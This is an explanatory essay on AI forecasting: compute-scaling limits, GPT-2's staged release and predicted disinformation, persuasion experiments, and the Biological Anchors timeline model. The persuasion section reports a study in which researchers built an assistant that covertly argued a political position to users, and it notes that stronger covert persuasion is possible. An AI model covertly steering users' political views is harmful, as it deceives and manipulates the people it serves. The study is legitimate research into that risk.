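The analysis concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, were likely to be feasible. It projected that power would run short first, then chips. A run of that size would need about 6 gigawatts, even with more efficient chips and longer training. In late 2026 the largest AI data centers are approaching one gigawatt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes growth at current rates as technically feasible until around 2030, but notes that experts disagree about what will happen after that.

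Training time may become a limit sooner. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive while the model is still training. Leading developers should reach that length around 2027. If run lengths then stop increasing and nothing else changes, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about threefold a year. Developers could avoid this by buying chips even faster.

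It is uncertain whether they can afford to. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that investment by five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, which would make them more dependent on borrowing. A later case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Josh You of Epoch AI has made a new version of Carey's argument. OpenAI's compute has been quadrupling each year, while the world's total has only been tripling. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total and both grew at OpenAI's rate, they would have 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its investment every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Josh You thinks this would be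 possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, the growth of compute would have to slow around the end of the decade. He still expects models to keep improving, because companies would be adding chips and the chips would be getting better.

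## GPT-2 and the forecast of mass machine-written disinformation, 2018 to 2020

In February 2018, 26 researchers, including Dario Amodei and Ben Garfinkel, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which looked at attacks that were already possible or might become so within five years. They reasoned that an attacker usually has to choose between sending a crude message to many people and a tailored message to a few, because tailoring takes skilled labour. If AI did that labour, attackers could send tailored messages to many people.

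"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" described political scenarios that included fake videos of national leaders, personalised messages to voters in swing districts, and floods of text that drown out real information. It said these were not definitive forecasts, and that it was "unclear to what extent political bots succeed in shaping public opinion."

### What OpenAI predicted and what the press added

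On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI released only a small version, with about 8% of the parameters.

*Better language models and their implications* (2019) made one prediction about larger models, that their performance would keep improving with more compute and data. On misuse, it said OpenAI could "imagine" people using such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing information). It also said that technology was making disinformation campaigns cheaper and that the public would need to become more sceptical of online text. Unlike Sutskever's 2017 email, the announcement gave no dates. It also did not estimate how much disinformation to expect or mention votes. OpenAI called its decision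 to withhold the full model an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today."

The press made this sound much more certain. Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, wrote in the Independent that the creators considered the software "too dangerous to make public." That phrase does not appear in the announcement, which expressed concern about large language models in general and said that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Many language researchers were annoyed. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised their complaints, including that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had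 never relied so much on social media for the truth.

The fear of machine-written disinformation combines three claims: models can write convincing falsehoods (capability), people will use them to do so at scale (adoption), and this will change beliefs or votes (impact). OpenAI made the first claim openly, suggested the second, and mostly left readers to infer the third.

### The staged release

OpenAI released the model in four steps, and researchers at Cornell University measured how credible readers found its news stories:

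| Release | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Not reported |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The Cornell researchers gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article and had it write the rest. According to OpenAI, 72% of one group of readers in an early test found its articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones. A person had picked the better samples, so the researchers repeated the work with an automated process, which produced the scores in the table. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

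This is reasonable evidence for the first claim, at least for short news stories, but it is narrow. According to the methods appendix of *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the first experiment began with a single story about North Korea and had 125 readers per version. Readers can also find an article credible without changing their minds because of it.

OpenAI built a detector for machine-written text that was right about 95% of the time, but estimated that a working system would need 99.9% or better. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 posts are machine-written. A detector that is 95% accurate on both kinds flags 95 of those and 495 posts by people, so about five in six of the posts it flags were written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one in eleven would be.

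OpenAI also watched online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which had declined by mid-May, but no sign that anyone was doing it. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted the talk, and noted that the people involved showed little technical understanding. They concluded that the threat from unskilled users was less immediate than they had believed, but warned that they could not see what governments and sophisticated criminals were doing. They also made a good forecast, though they declined to date it: demand would eventually lead someone to build an easy public interface for generating text, which would let unskilled people misuse it.

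By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a language model more than five times as large. Students at Brown University published their own version, partly to show that they could. Jack Clark, who helped write both the 2018 report and the GPT-2 announcement, wrote five years later that people had wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He suspects there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply released the model.

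### Propaganda and elections since 2019

In his retrospective in *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) found that everything on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less effect than he had expected. The use he thought most disruptive, producing low-grade content to make money, was not on the list. He explained that OpenAI had imagined what an evil version of itself would do with the model, but few organisations have its skills. Misuse grew once products like ChatGPT made the technology easy to use.

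The first covert campaigns that OpenAI reported removing from its services used AI to write more posts with fewer errors. According to Michigan Public (2024), the posts reached few real people, and some of the real users who replied called them fake. Ben Nimmo, who led OpenAI's investigations, said the operators had new technology but had not solved "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it."

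According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats to the 2026 Midterms* (2026), the 2024 American election was supposed to be the "first AI election". In December 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 AI-made items from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during the year's major elections. Both findings cover only items that people noticed, so well-disguised text could be missing, but enough of it to change public debate should have left more traces.

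Use has grown since then. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably from China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described accounts whose operators invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social networks. In October, OpenAI announced that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who says legitimate outlets had been publishing the work. The Iranian operation is very close to what OpenAI imagined in 2019. OpenAI can see only its own services, so its reports miss operators who run downloadable models on their own machines.

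The largest recorded growth has been in open campaigning. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million before the November 2026 midterms, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). One ad showed a Republican candidate embracing Hillary Clinton. Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that the effect was yet to be seen.

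The second claim has therefore come true only in part, and late. People do use AI for political deception, but most visibly in paid advertising, where the sponsor buys an audience, rather than in the mass of covert text that many readers feared in 2019.

### Can AI out-persuade experts?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can change minds. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes.

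| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place.

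The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produced. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. These results support the first claim far more strongly than the GPT-2 tests did.

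In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The effects faded, however. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

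### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in those experiments had agreed to talk with someone who would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first kept the ordinary assistant. The second had an assistant that argued against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The third used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

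The covert assistant shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, these shifts come to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so that effect could be zero.

After five weeks the assistant had brought up basic income with only a third of its users, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the site. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Lack of exposure only partly explained the small effect, because the estimate was still just 0.068 for people who heard the arguments because of the experiment. Users whose habits gave the assistant many chances to raise the subject heard the arguments more than twice as often as those whose habits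 gave it few, but were no more persuaded. A typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences naming the policy, compared with 212 in an open one.

The tenfold gap somewhat overstates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert messages were days or weeks old. If the open effect faded as Hackenburg and colleagues found, it would be about 0.05 after several months. The covert assistant's instructions were also unusually mild, and a determined company could train a model to be more forceful. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues chose a policy on which few Americans have firm views, and paid people to use the assistant at least ten times a week.

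### Why strong persuasion may barely move a society

The effect of persuasion on a whole population depends on three quantities:

average shift = share of people reached × shift in each person reached × share of the shift that lasts

If 2% of the public had a conversation as effective as those in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, average opinion would shift by 0.02 × 12.9 = 0.26 points at first, and the shift would be about 0.04 points after several months. If conversations shifted a yes-or-no vote by 21 points among the people who had them, a campaign would have to reach nearly 5% of voters just before the election to shift the overall vote by one point. In a country with 155 million voters, that is over 7 million conversations. Opponents with the same technology could cancel part of the effect, and most people hold firmer views on candidates than on basic income.

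Few people seek out such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and requests for a voting recommendation in 0.01%. The number could still grow, as one in five voters in a survey reported by Xinhua planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot.

Articles and posts, the main worry in 2019, need distribution even more than conversations do, because writing more of them does not create readers. Social networks also catch fake accounts largely by their behaviour, such as how many share an internet address and how fast they post, which better prose does not hide. Solaiman and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring in 2019. Their reasoning fits later cases described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), in which the popularity of the accounts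 that posted the material seems to have mattered more than the use of AI.

AI persuasion could still do harm. A shift of a fraction of a point can decide a close election, and a company with hundreds of millions of users already has an audience. Velez and colleagues argue that users would notice and leave, but their results show only a weak deterrent. Participants rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, yet they trusted it and used it about as much as the control group did.

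### The case for OpenAI's caution

OpenAI's decision may have been reasonable even though the feared harm did not follow. It could end a delay at any time but could never take back a released model. A delay is worthwhile if:

chance of harm × size of harm × share of it the delay prevents > cost of the delay

If the chance of harm is 1% and a delay prevents a tenth of it, the delay is justified only if the harm would be more than 1,000 times as large as the loss from waiting. That is possible when the loss is a nine-month wait for one research model. The assumption that a delay would prevent a tenth of the harm is weak, since others were copying GPT-2 within months. This defence should be judged by what OpenAI knew in February 2019, not by what happened later. By that standard, a temporary pause was easy to justify, but OpenAI had little evidence for its list of misuses. Clark concedes that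 OpenAI had studied synthetic news articles but had run no experiment on impersonation.

A warning can also help to prevent what it predicts. OpenAI's caution encouraged work on detection, and companies now train models to refuse some requests. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. But prevention is a poor explanation for why most of the predicted misuse didn't happen with GPT-2, because anyone could download the full model from November 2019. By Clark's account, most of that misuse came only with better systems.

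It is more plausible that safeguards prevented mass disinformation from later models. Researchers could test this by comparing propagandists who use closely monitored services with those who use downloadable models, whose safeguards are easier to remove. If the second group also fails to find an audience, the obstacle is distribution, and safeguards make little difference. If the second group does much better, the safeguards are working. The number of banned accounts isn't enough to tell, because it doesn't show what those accounts would have achieved.

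The harm may also still come, and some of it might not involve persuasion. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports experts' concern that voters will start to doubt genuine material. Brundage and colleagues had warned in 2018 that good forgeries would make it easier for people to deny real evidence against them, and neither persuasion experiment measures this. Researchers could check for growing harm at each election by repeating the eight-week experiment with the newest models and testing whether voters still believe authentic recordings. A rise in the share of people reached, in the shift per person or in disbelief of authentic recordings would support the warning. Anyone who makes the forecast now should say how large a rise they expect and by which election, because otherwise an election without such a rise could not count as evidence against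 it.

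## The Biological Anchors model and its one large error, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) and when somebody could afford it. Her median date for TAI was about 2050. By early 2026, the dates under serious discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra showed her working more fully than most believers in scaling, and because she wrote down every input, others could check each one against later measurements.

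Cotra counted AI as transformative if it would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Most people who have judged her forecast treat transformative AI as the same thing as AGI, although AGI is usually defined by its abilities rather than its effects.

Moravec had compared the speed of a computer with that of a brain, while Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a network with a brain's abilities, which is a far larger number. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) places her report in a line of work that runs from Moravec and Legg to *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model. The report is also linked to OpenAI's early forecasts because it grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, though Cotra stressed that the conclusions were her own.

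### From a brain to a training run

Most of Cotra's probability rested on one calculation:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon in subjective seconds × number of training examples

A subjective second is the time a model needs to take in about as much information as a person does in one second. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOPS. She thought engineers' designs were somewhat less efficient than the brain, so she multiplied this by ten to get 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.

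Networks with more parameters need more examples. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. Cotra thought a transformative model would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, judging by how fast people read, speak and react and how often the brain's synapses fire. She settled on about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

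The horizon is the amount of experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it. A network that predicts text gets feedback after every token, while one learning to run a company might get feedback on a decision only months later. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Her totals imply roughly 10^15 examples. A one-second horizon then gives 10^16 × 1 × 10^15 = 10^31 FLOP, and a horizon of 10^7 seconds, almost four months, gives 10^38.

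She split this calculation into three versions by horizon and added three other anchors, her term for biological quantities that might resemble the compute required. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

| Anchor | What sets the compute required | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
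| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Lifetime | The computation one brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |

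The choice of anchor matters because the lifetime anchor puts the compute needed to train transformative AI too low. A brain running at 10^15 FLOPS for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, performs 10^24 operations. Training GPT-4 took around 20 times as many, and GPT-4 was not transformative. Cotra was right to give such low figures little weight.

Her forecast about abilities has been more accurate. She thought networks trained with short horizons could automate more than 5% of paid human work, or make it much more efficient. Her example was a customer-service agent. A developer would train a language model on internet text, train it further on transcripts of real calls, and then improve its answers by reinforcement learning from human ratings. OpenAI made ChatGPT in much the same way two years later. Cotra also listed programming, personal assistance and research assistance as candidates.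 GPT-3 had come out two months before her draft, so these uses were easier to foresee than they had been for Frey and Osborne in 2013. She also included factory work such as tying knots and folding, which has progressed more slowly.

### From compute to a date

The second half of the model estimates how much effective compute a developer could afford each year:

affordable effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

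The probability for a given year is then the share of Cotra's distribution of compute requirements that lies below the amount affordable that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports the results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's overall median was slightly earlier, 2050, because she also considered factors outside the model. When she announced the draft, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" (*Draft report on AI timelines*).

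Scott Alexander returned to the forecast in February 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. His post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements, which John Crox had used in a 2025 review of a related model.

| Input | Cotra's growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute of the largest training run | 1.8-fold (1.4 from spending × 1.3 from cheaper computing) | 3.6-fold |
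| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.4-fold | 10.7-fold |

Alexander writes that Cotra expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, but this looks like a slip. The 3.6 is Epoch AI's measurement for physical compute alone, and Cotra's own rates multiply to about 2.4. Her forecast of effective compute was therefore further off than Alexander implies.

Alexander considers Cotra's figures for spending and prices close to correct. The largest omission from her compute forecast was growth in the length of training runs, which she treated as fixed. Longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in compute. Without them, the measured 3.6-fold growth falls to about 2.35-fold, which is much closer to Cotra's 1.8-fold but still above it.

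She did better still over the first five years. She expected spending to rise steeply from 2020, with the most expensive training run costing about $1 billion by 2025, and then to double every two years. Alexander said in the comments at Astral Codex Ten that she had predicted the size of the largest model of 2025 almost exactly. When a reader objected that no forecast from before ChatGPT could have foreseen the investment boom, Alexander replied that she had got this part right. Algorithmic progress was therefore the one input that was badly wrong from the start.

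### What AlexNet could not show

Cotra acknowledged this weakness. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, adding that she had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet. The 2019 model needed 44 times less than AlexNet had. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency rose 1.7-fold a year.

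A second source, a 2013 survey of six fields of computing, suggested a halving time between 13 and 36 months. Cotra chose a rate near the slow end. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on reducing the computation needed to pass a fixed image test, but could not do the same for a transformative model that did not exist yet. Such a model might also need progress on several problems at once, such as vision, language and movement. She said that readers might reasonably adjust the rate toward faster progress instead.

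Her adjustment from 1.7 to 1.3 accounts for about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale, and the rest came from the AlexNet trend. By 2019 AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target, and researchers had already found most of the large savings. According to Alexander, later work showed that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The switch to the Transformer also saved far more compute in large models than in small ones, a difference that could not have shown up in a test that held performance at the level of a small network from 2012.

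Epoch AI's newer estimate is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. Crox's review, *Takeoff speeds update*, lists further doubts. Some of the measured improvement comes from tuning that works for one family of models and does not carry over to the next. Better algorithms also may not act as a simple multiplier on compute, in which case no single yearly rate would describe them. *GATE* has the same weakness and concedes that its version of effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and misses differences between small and large scales.

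Cotra's 1.3 lies below the whole interval, so it is fairly safe to say that it was too low, but harder to say by how much.

### How a yearly rate moves the date by decades

GPT-3 used about 10^23 FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's range of requirements was around 10^35. That leaves a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. At a constant rate of growth:

years needed = 12 ÷ log10(yearly growth in effective compute)

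| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 2.4-fold | 32 | 2052 |
| Measured compute, no algorithmic progress | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Cotra's compute, measured algorithmic progress | 5.5-fold | 16 | 2036 |
| Measured compute and algorithmic progress | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by 16 years. Even the AlexNet rate of 1.7, before Cotra adjusted it downwards, would have given about 2044. Adjusting it upwards by the same proportion would have given about 2040. Across Epoch AI's full interval for algorithmic progress, and with the measured growth in compute, the gap closes in 9 to 15 years.

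This arithmetic simplifies Cotra's model, which used a range of requirements instead of a single gap, let growth rates change over time, and capped spending and total algorithmic gains. The first row matches her median of about 2050 partly by luck, because faster early spending and later caps push the date in opposite directions. The calculation still shows the scale of the effect. An error in a yearly rate compounds, while a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date once, by about 2.7 years at Cotra's rates and one year at the measured ones.

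### Davidson's model and Crox's review

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's approach by letting AI take over part of the research that improves AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years to pass between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040.

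Davidson had assumed that effective compute would at first grow about 2.5-fold a year, almost the same rate as Cotra. When Crox replaced this with Epoch AI's figures, which by then came to about 12-fold a year, the date moved to late 2034. Those figures accounted for only about half of the change to 2030, although Alexander writes that Crox reached 2030 by putting them into the model.

The rest came from lowering the compute required. Crox estimated that AI systems from late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the work in AI research, and that they had used around 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. In Davidson's model, going from automating 1% of tasks to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from 2.5%, Crox estimated that full automation would take 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 1/5,000 of Davidson's original 10^36. That change alone would have moved the date to 2032. With both changes,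 the model gave late 2028, and Crox's average across several scenarios was 2030.

Of the two corrections, the one to growth rates is more trustworthy. Anyone can check the growth of compute against published models, and algorithmic progress at least has several independent estimates. The 2.5% is one person's judgement, which Crox admitted was hard to ground in data. It is also hard to test, because a task counts as automatable if a company could profitably hand it to AI after up to a year of adjustments, whether or not any company has done so. Crox thought the true figure could be 0.25% or 15%, and either would have shifted the date substantially.

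### How the critics fared

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, objected that the model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computing power, would continue. Given enough decades of growth, developers will be able to afford any amount of compute, even enough to repeat the whole of animal evolution. Alexander replies that every forecast assumes some background trend, and that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. An aside turned out to matter more than this main objection. Nostalgebraist pointed out that Cotra's whole forecast of algorithmic progress depended on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things." That forecast was the input that failed, but Nostalgebraist had offered the criticism as a reason to distrust the dates, without predicting that AI would come sooner.

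Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected the method altogether. He thought that biological quantities were a poor guide to how much compute an engineered mind would need. He also thought that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s to produce such a mind, people working hard on new approaches would probably find a faster one, which would make the calculation irrelevant.

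No new method has displaced deep learning. Alexander considers the reasoning models that arrived in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, a real change but too small to count. Yudkowsky's conclusion that 2050 was too late has held up better than the mechanism he proposed, because his argument also allowed for deep learning to succeed early.

His doubts about the anchors are harder to judge. Alexander argues that the anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancelled out and the average was close to the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. He also thinks results from recent models rule out the shortest horizons. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. By early 2026 this was many hours, and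 AGI had still not arrived.

But METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon describes how long its trainers must wait for feedback. Models trained mainly to predict the next token, and then with reinforcement learning on longer problems, can now do tasks that take people a day. This suggests that long tasks may not need long training horizons, which favours Cotra's lower estimates. No one has tested those estimates yet, because growth of 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3 would have brought effective compute to about 10^30 FLOP by late 2026, short of her lowest figure for a brain-sized network.

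The anchors will be easier to judge once AGI arrives. At the measured rates, effective compute should pass 10^31 FLOP around the end of 2027 and 10^35 in about 2032. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, Cotra's central estimate of the compute required was very accurate, and her growth rates were the main problem. If it arrives in 2027, that estimate was also too high, by a factor of roughly 10,000. Correcting her rate of algorithmic progress would then not have been enough to make the forecast accurate, and Yudkowsky would have been right to distrust the anchors.

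Marius Hobbhahn, now head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, made a more technical criticism in 2022. He wrote that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for important inputs, such as how fast computing prices fall and how fast algorithms improve, instead of ranges that could change over time. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gave 2025 to 2040 as the most likely period for TAI. Of the three critics, Hobbhahn came closest to explaining what was wrong with the model and how to fix it.

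### What a sensitivity analysis would have caught

Cotra did test her assumptions informally. She published conservative and aggressive versions beside her best guess, along with a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own numbers. A formal sensitivity analysis would have varied one input at a time across its plausible range and recorded how far the date moved. The constant-rate calculation gives a rough idea of what she would have seen:

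| Input varied | Range | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|
| Compute required | 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP | 2041 to 2060 |
| Algorithmic progress, long-run trends published by 2020 | Halving every 13 to 36 months | 2042 to 2053 |
| Algorithmic progress, as measured later | 3-fold a year | 2036 |

The first row covers 19 years, so Cotra had good reason to work hardest on the compute required. The second covers 11 years, so algorithmic progress deserved far more attention, given how little research there was on it. By studying it more, she would also have seen that almost all of the uncertainty was on the early side of her estimate.

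Yet a sensitivity analysis depends on the ranges chosen for it, and one limited to those long-run trends would still have missed the measured rate. Hernandez and Brown had also reported faster gains over shorter periods. The Transformer matched an earlier translation model with 61 times less compute three years later, a gain of about 3.9-fold a year, and DeepMind's AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero with eight times less compute after one year. A range wide enough to include these results would have contained the measured rate of 3-fold a year. That would have raised the probability of early dates without necessarily moving the median far. As it was, her model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

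One reader of Alexander's article doubted that better technique would have helped. The reader suggested that social pressure may have more or less determined a respectable date in advance, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to compensate. The reader saw this as the motivated reasoning most people engage in, not as dishonesty. As evidence, the reader noted that Cotra later shortened her forecast as opinion around her shifted the same way, and that she attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. Alexander replied that she had little choice, because only one suitable study existed.

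Alexander is mostly right about algorithmic progress. The long-run AlexNet trend was a natural starting point, and most of the error would have remained even if Cotra had left the rate at 1.7. The reader's suspicion is harder to dismiss for the anchors and their weights, because those numbers could only be a matter of judgement. Nobody can test that suspicion directly, but a forecaster can guard against it by settling on the inputs before calculating the date.

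### Cotra's later forecasts

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. That was three months before ChatGPT's release, so the excitement over chatbots can't have caused the change.

Since then she has made shorter-range forecasts that she can check. In a January 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reviewed her predictions for 2025. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. She had expected the leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion in December 2025. It reached $30.5 billion, though the starting figure she had been given may have been too low.

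She predicted that the best model would have a METR time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, up from about five. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. In March, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026 and thought this much more likely within three to five years.

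In November 2026 METR, where Cotra now works, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra did not work on it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports the assessment's central estimate as progress at about twice the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. She noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but she did not present this as her median.

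Cotra had left this feedback out of the model, and Davidson added it. As recently as February, Alexander wrote that it had barely begun to have an effect. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, called the findings a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner. The findings also make the constant-rate calculation less useful from now on, because the yearly rate rises when AI speeds up research on algorithms.

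### Whether 2050 was too late

People still dispute whether AGI has arrived, and AI has not yet had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. So the claim that Cotra's date was too late rests partly on other forecasts. Lifland and colleagues now expect that AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Others remain more doubtful. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that METR's tasks are unusually well specified and AI still struggled with messy work such as running a business. When a reader asked Alexander how anyone could already call a forecast for the 2040s or 2050s wrong, he agreed that it was a judgement call.

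Holden Karnofsky, then Cotra's colleague, defended the report differently in 2021. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* calls her method the best available, and Karnofsky argued in a follow-up that it was meant to put bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it. The report may turn out to be correct that transformative AI was likely this century, and its argument for that was unusual at the time. But Cotra also published a median and a probability for each year, and readers used them.

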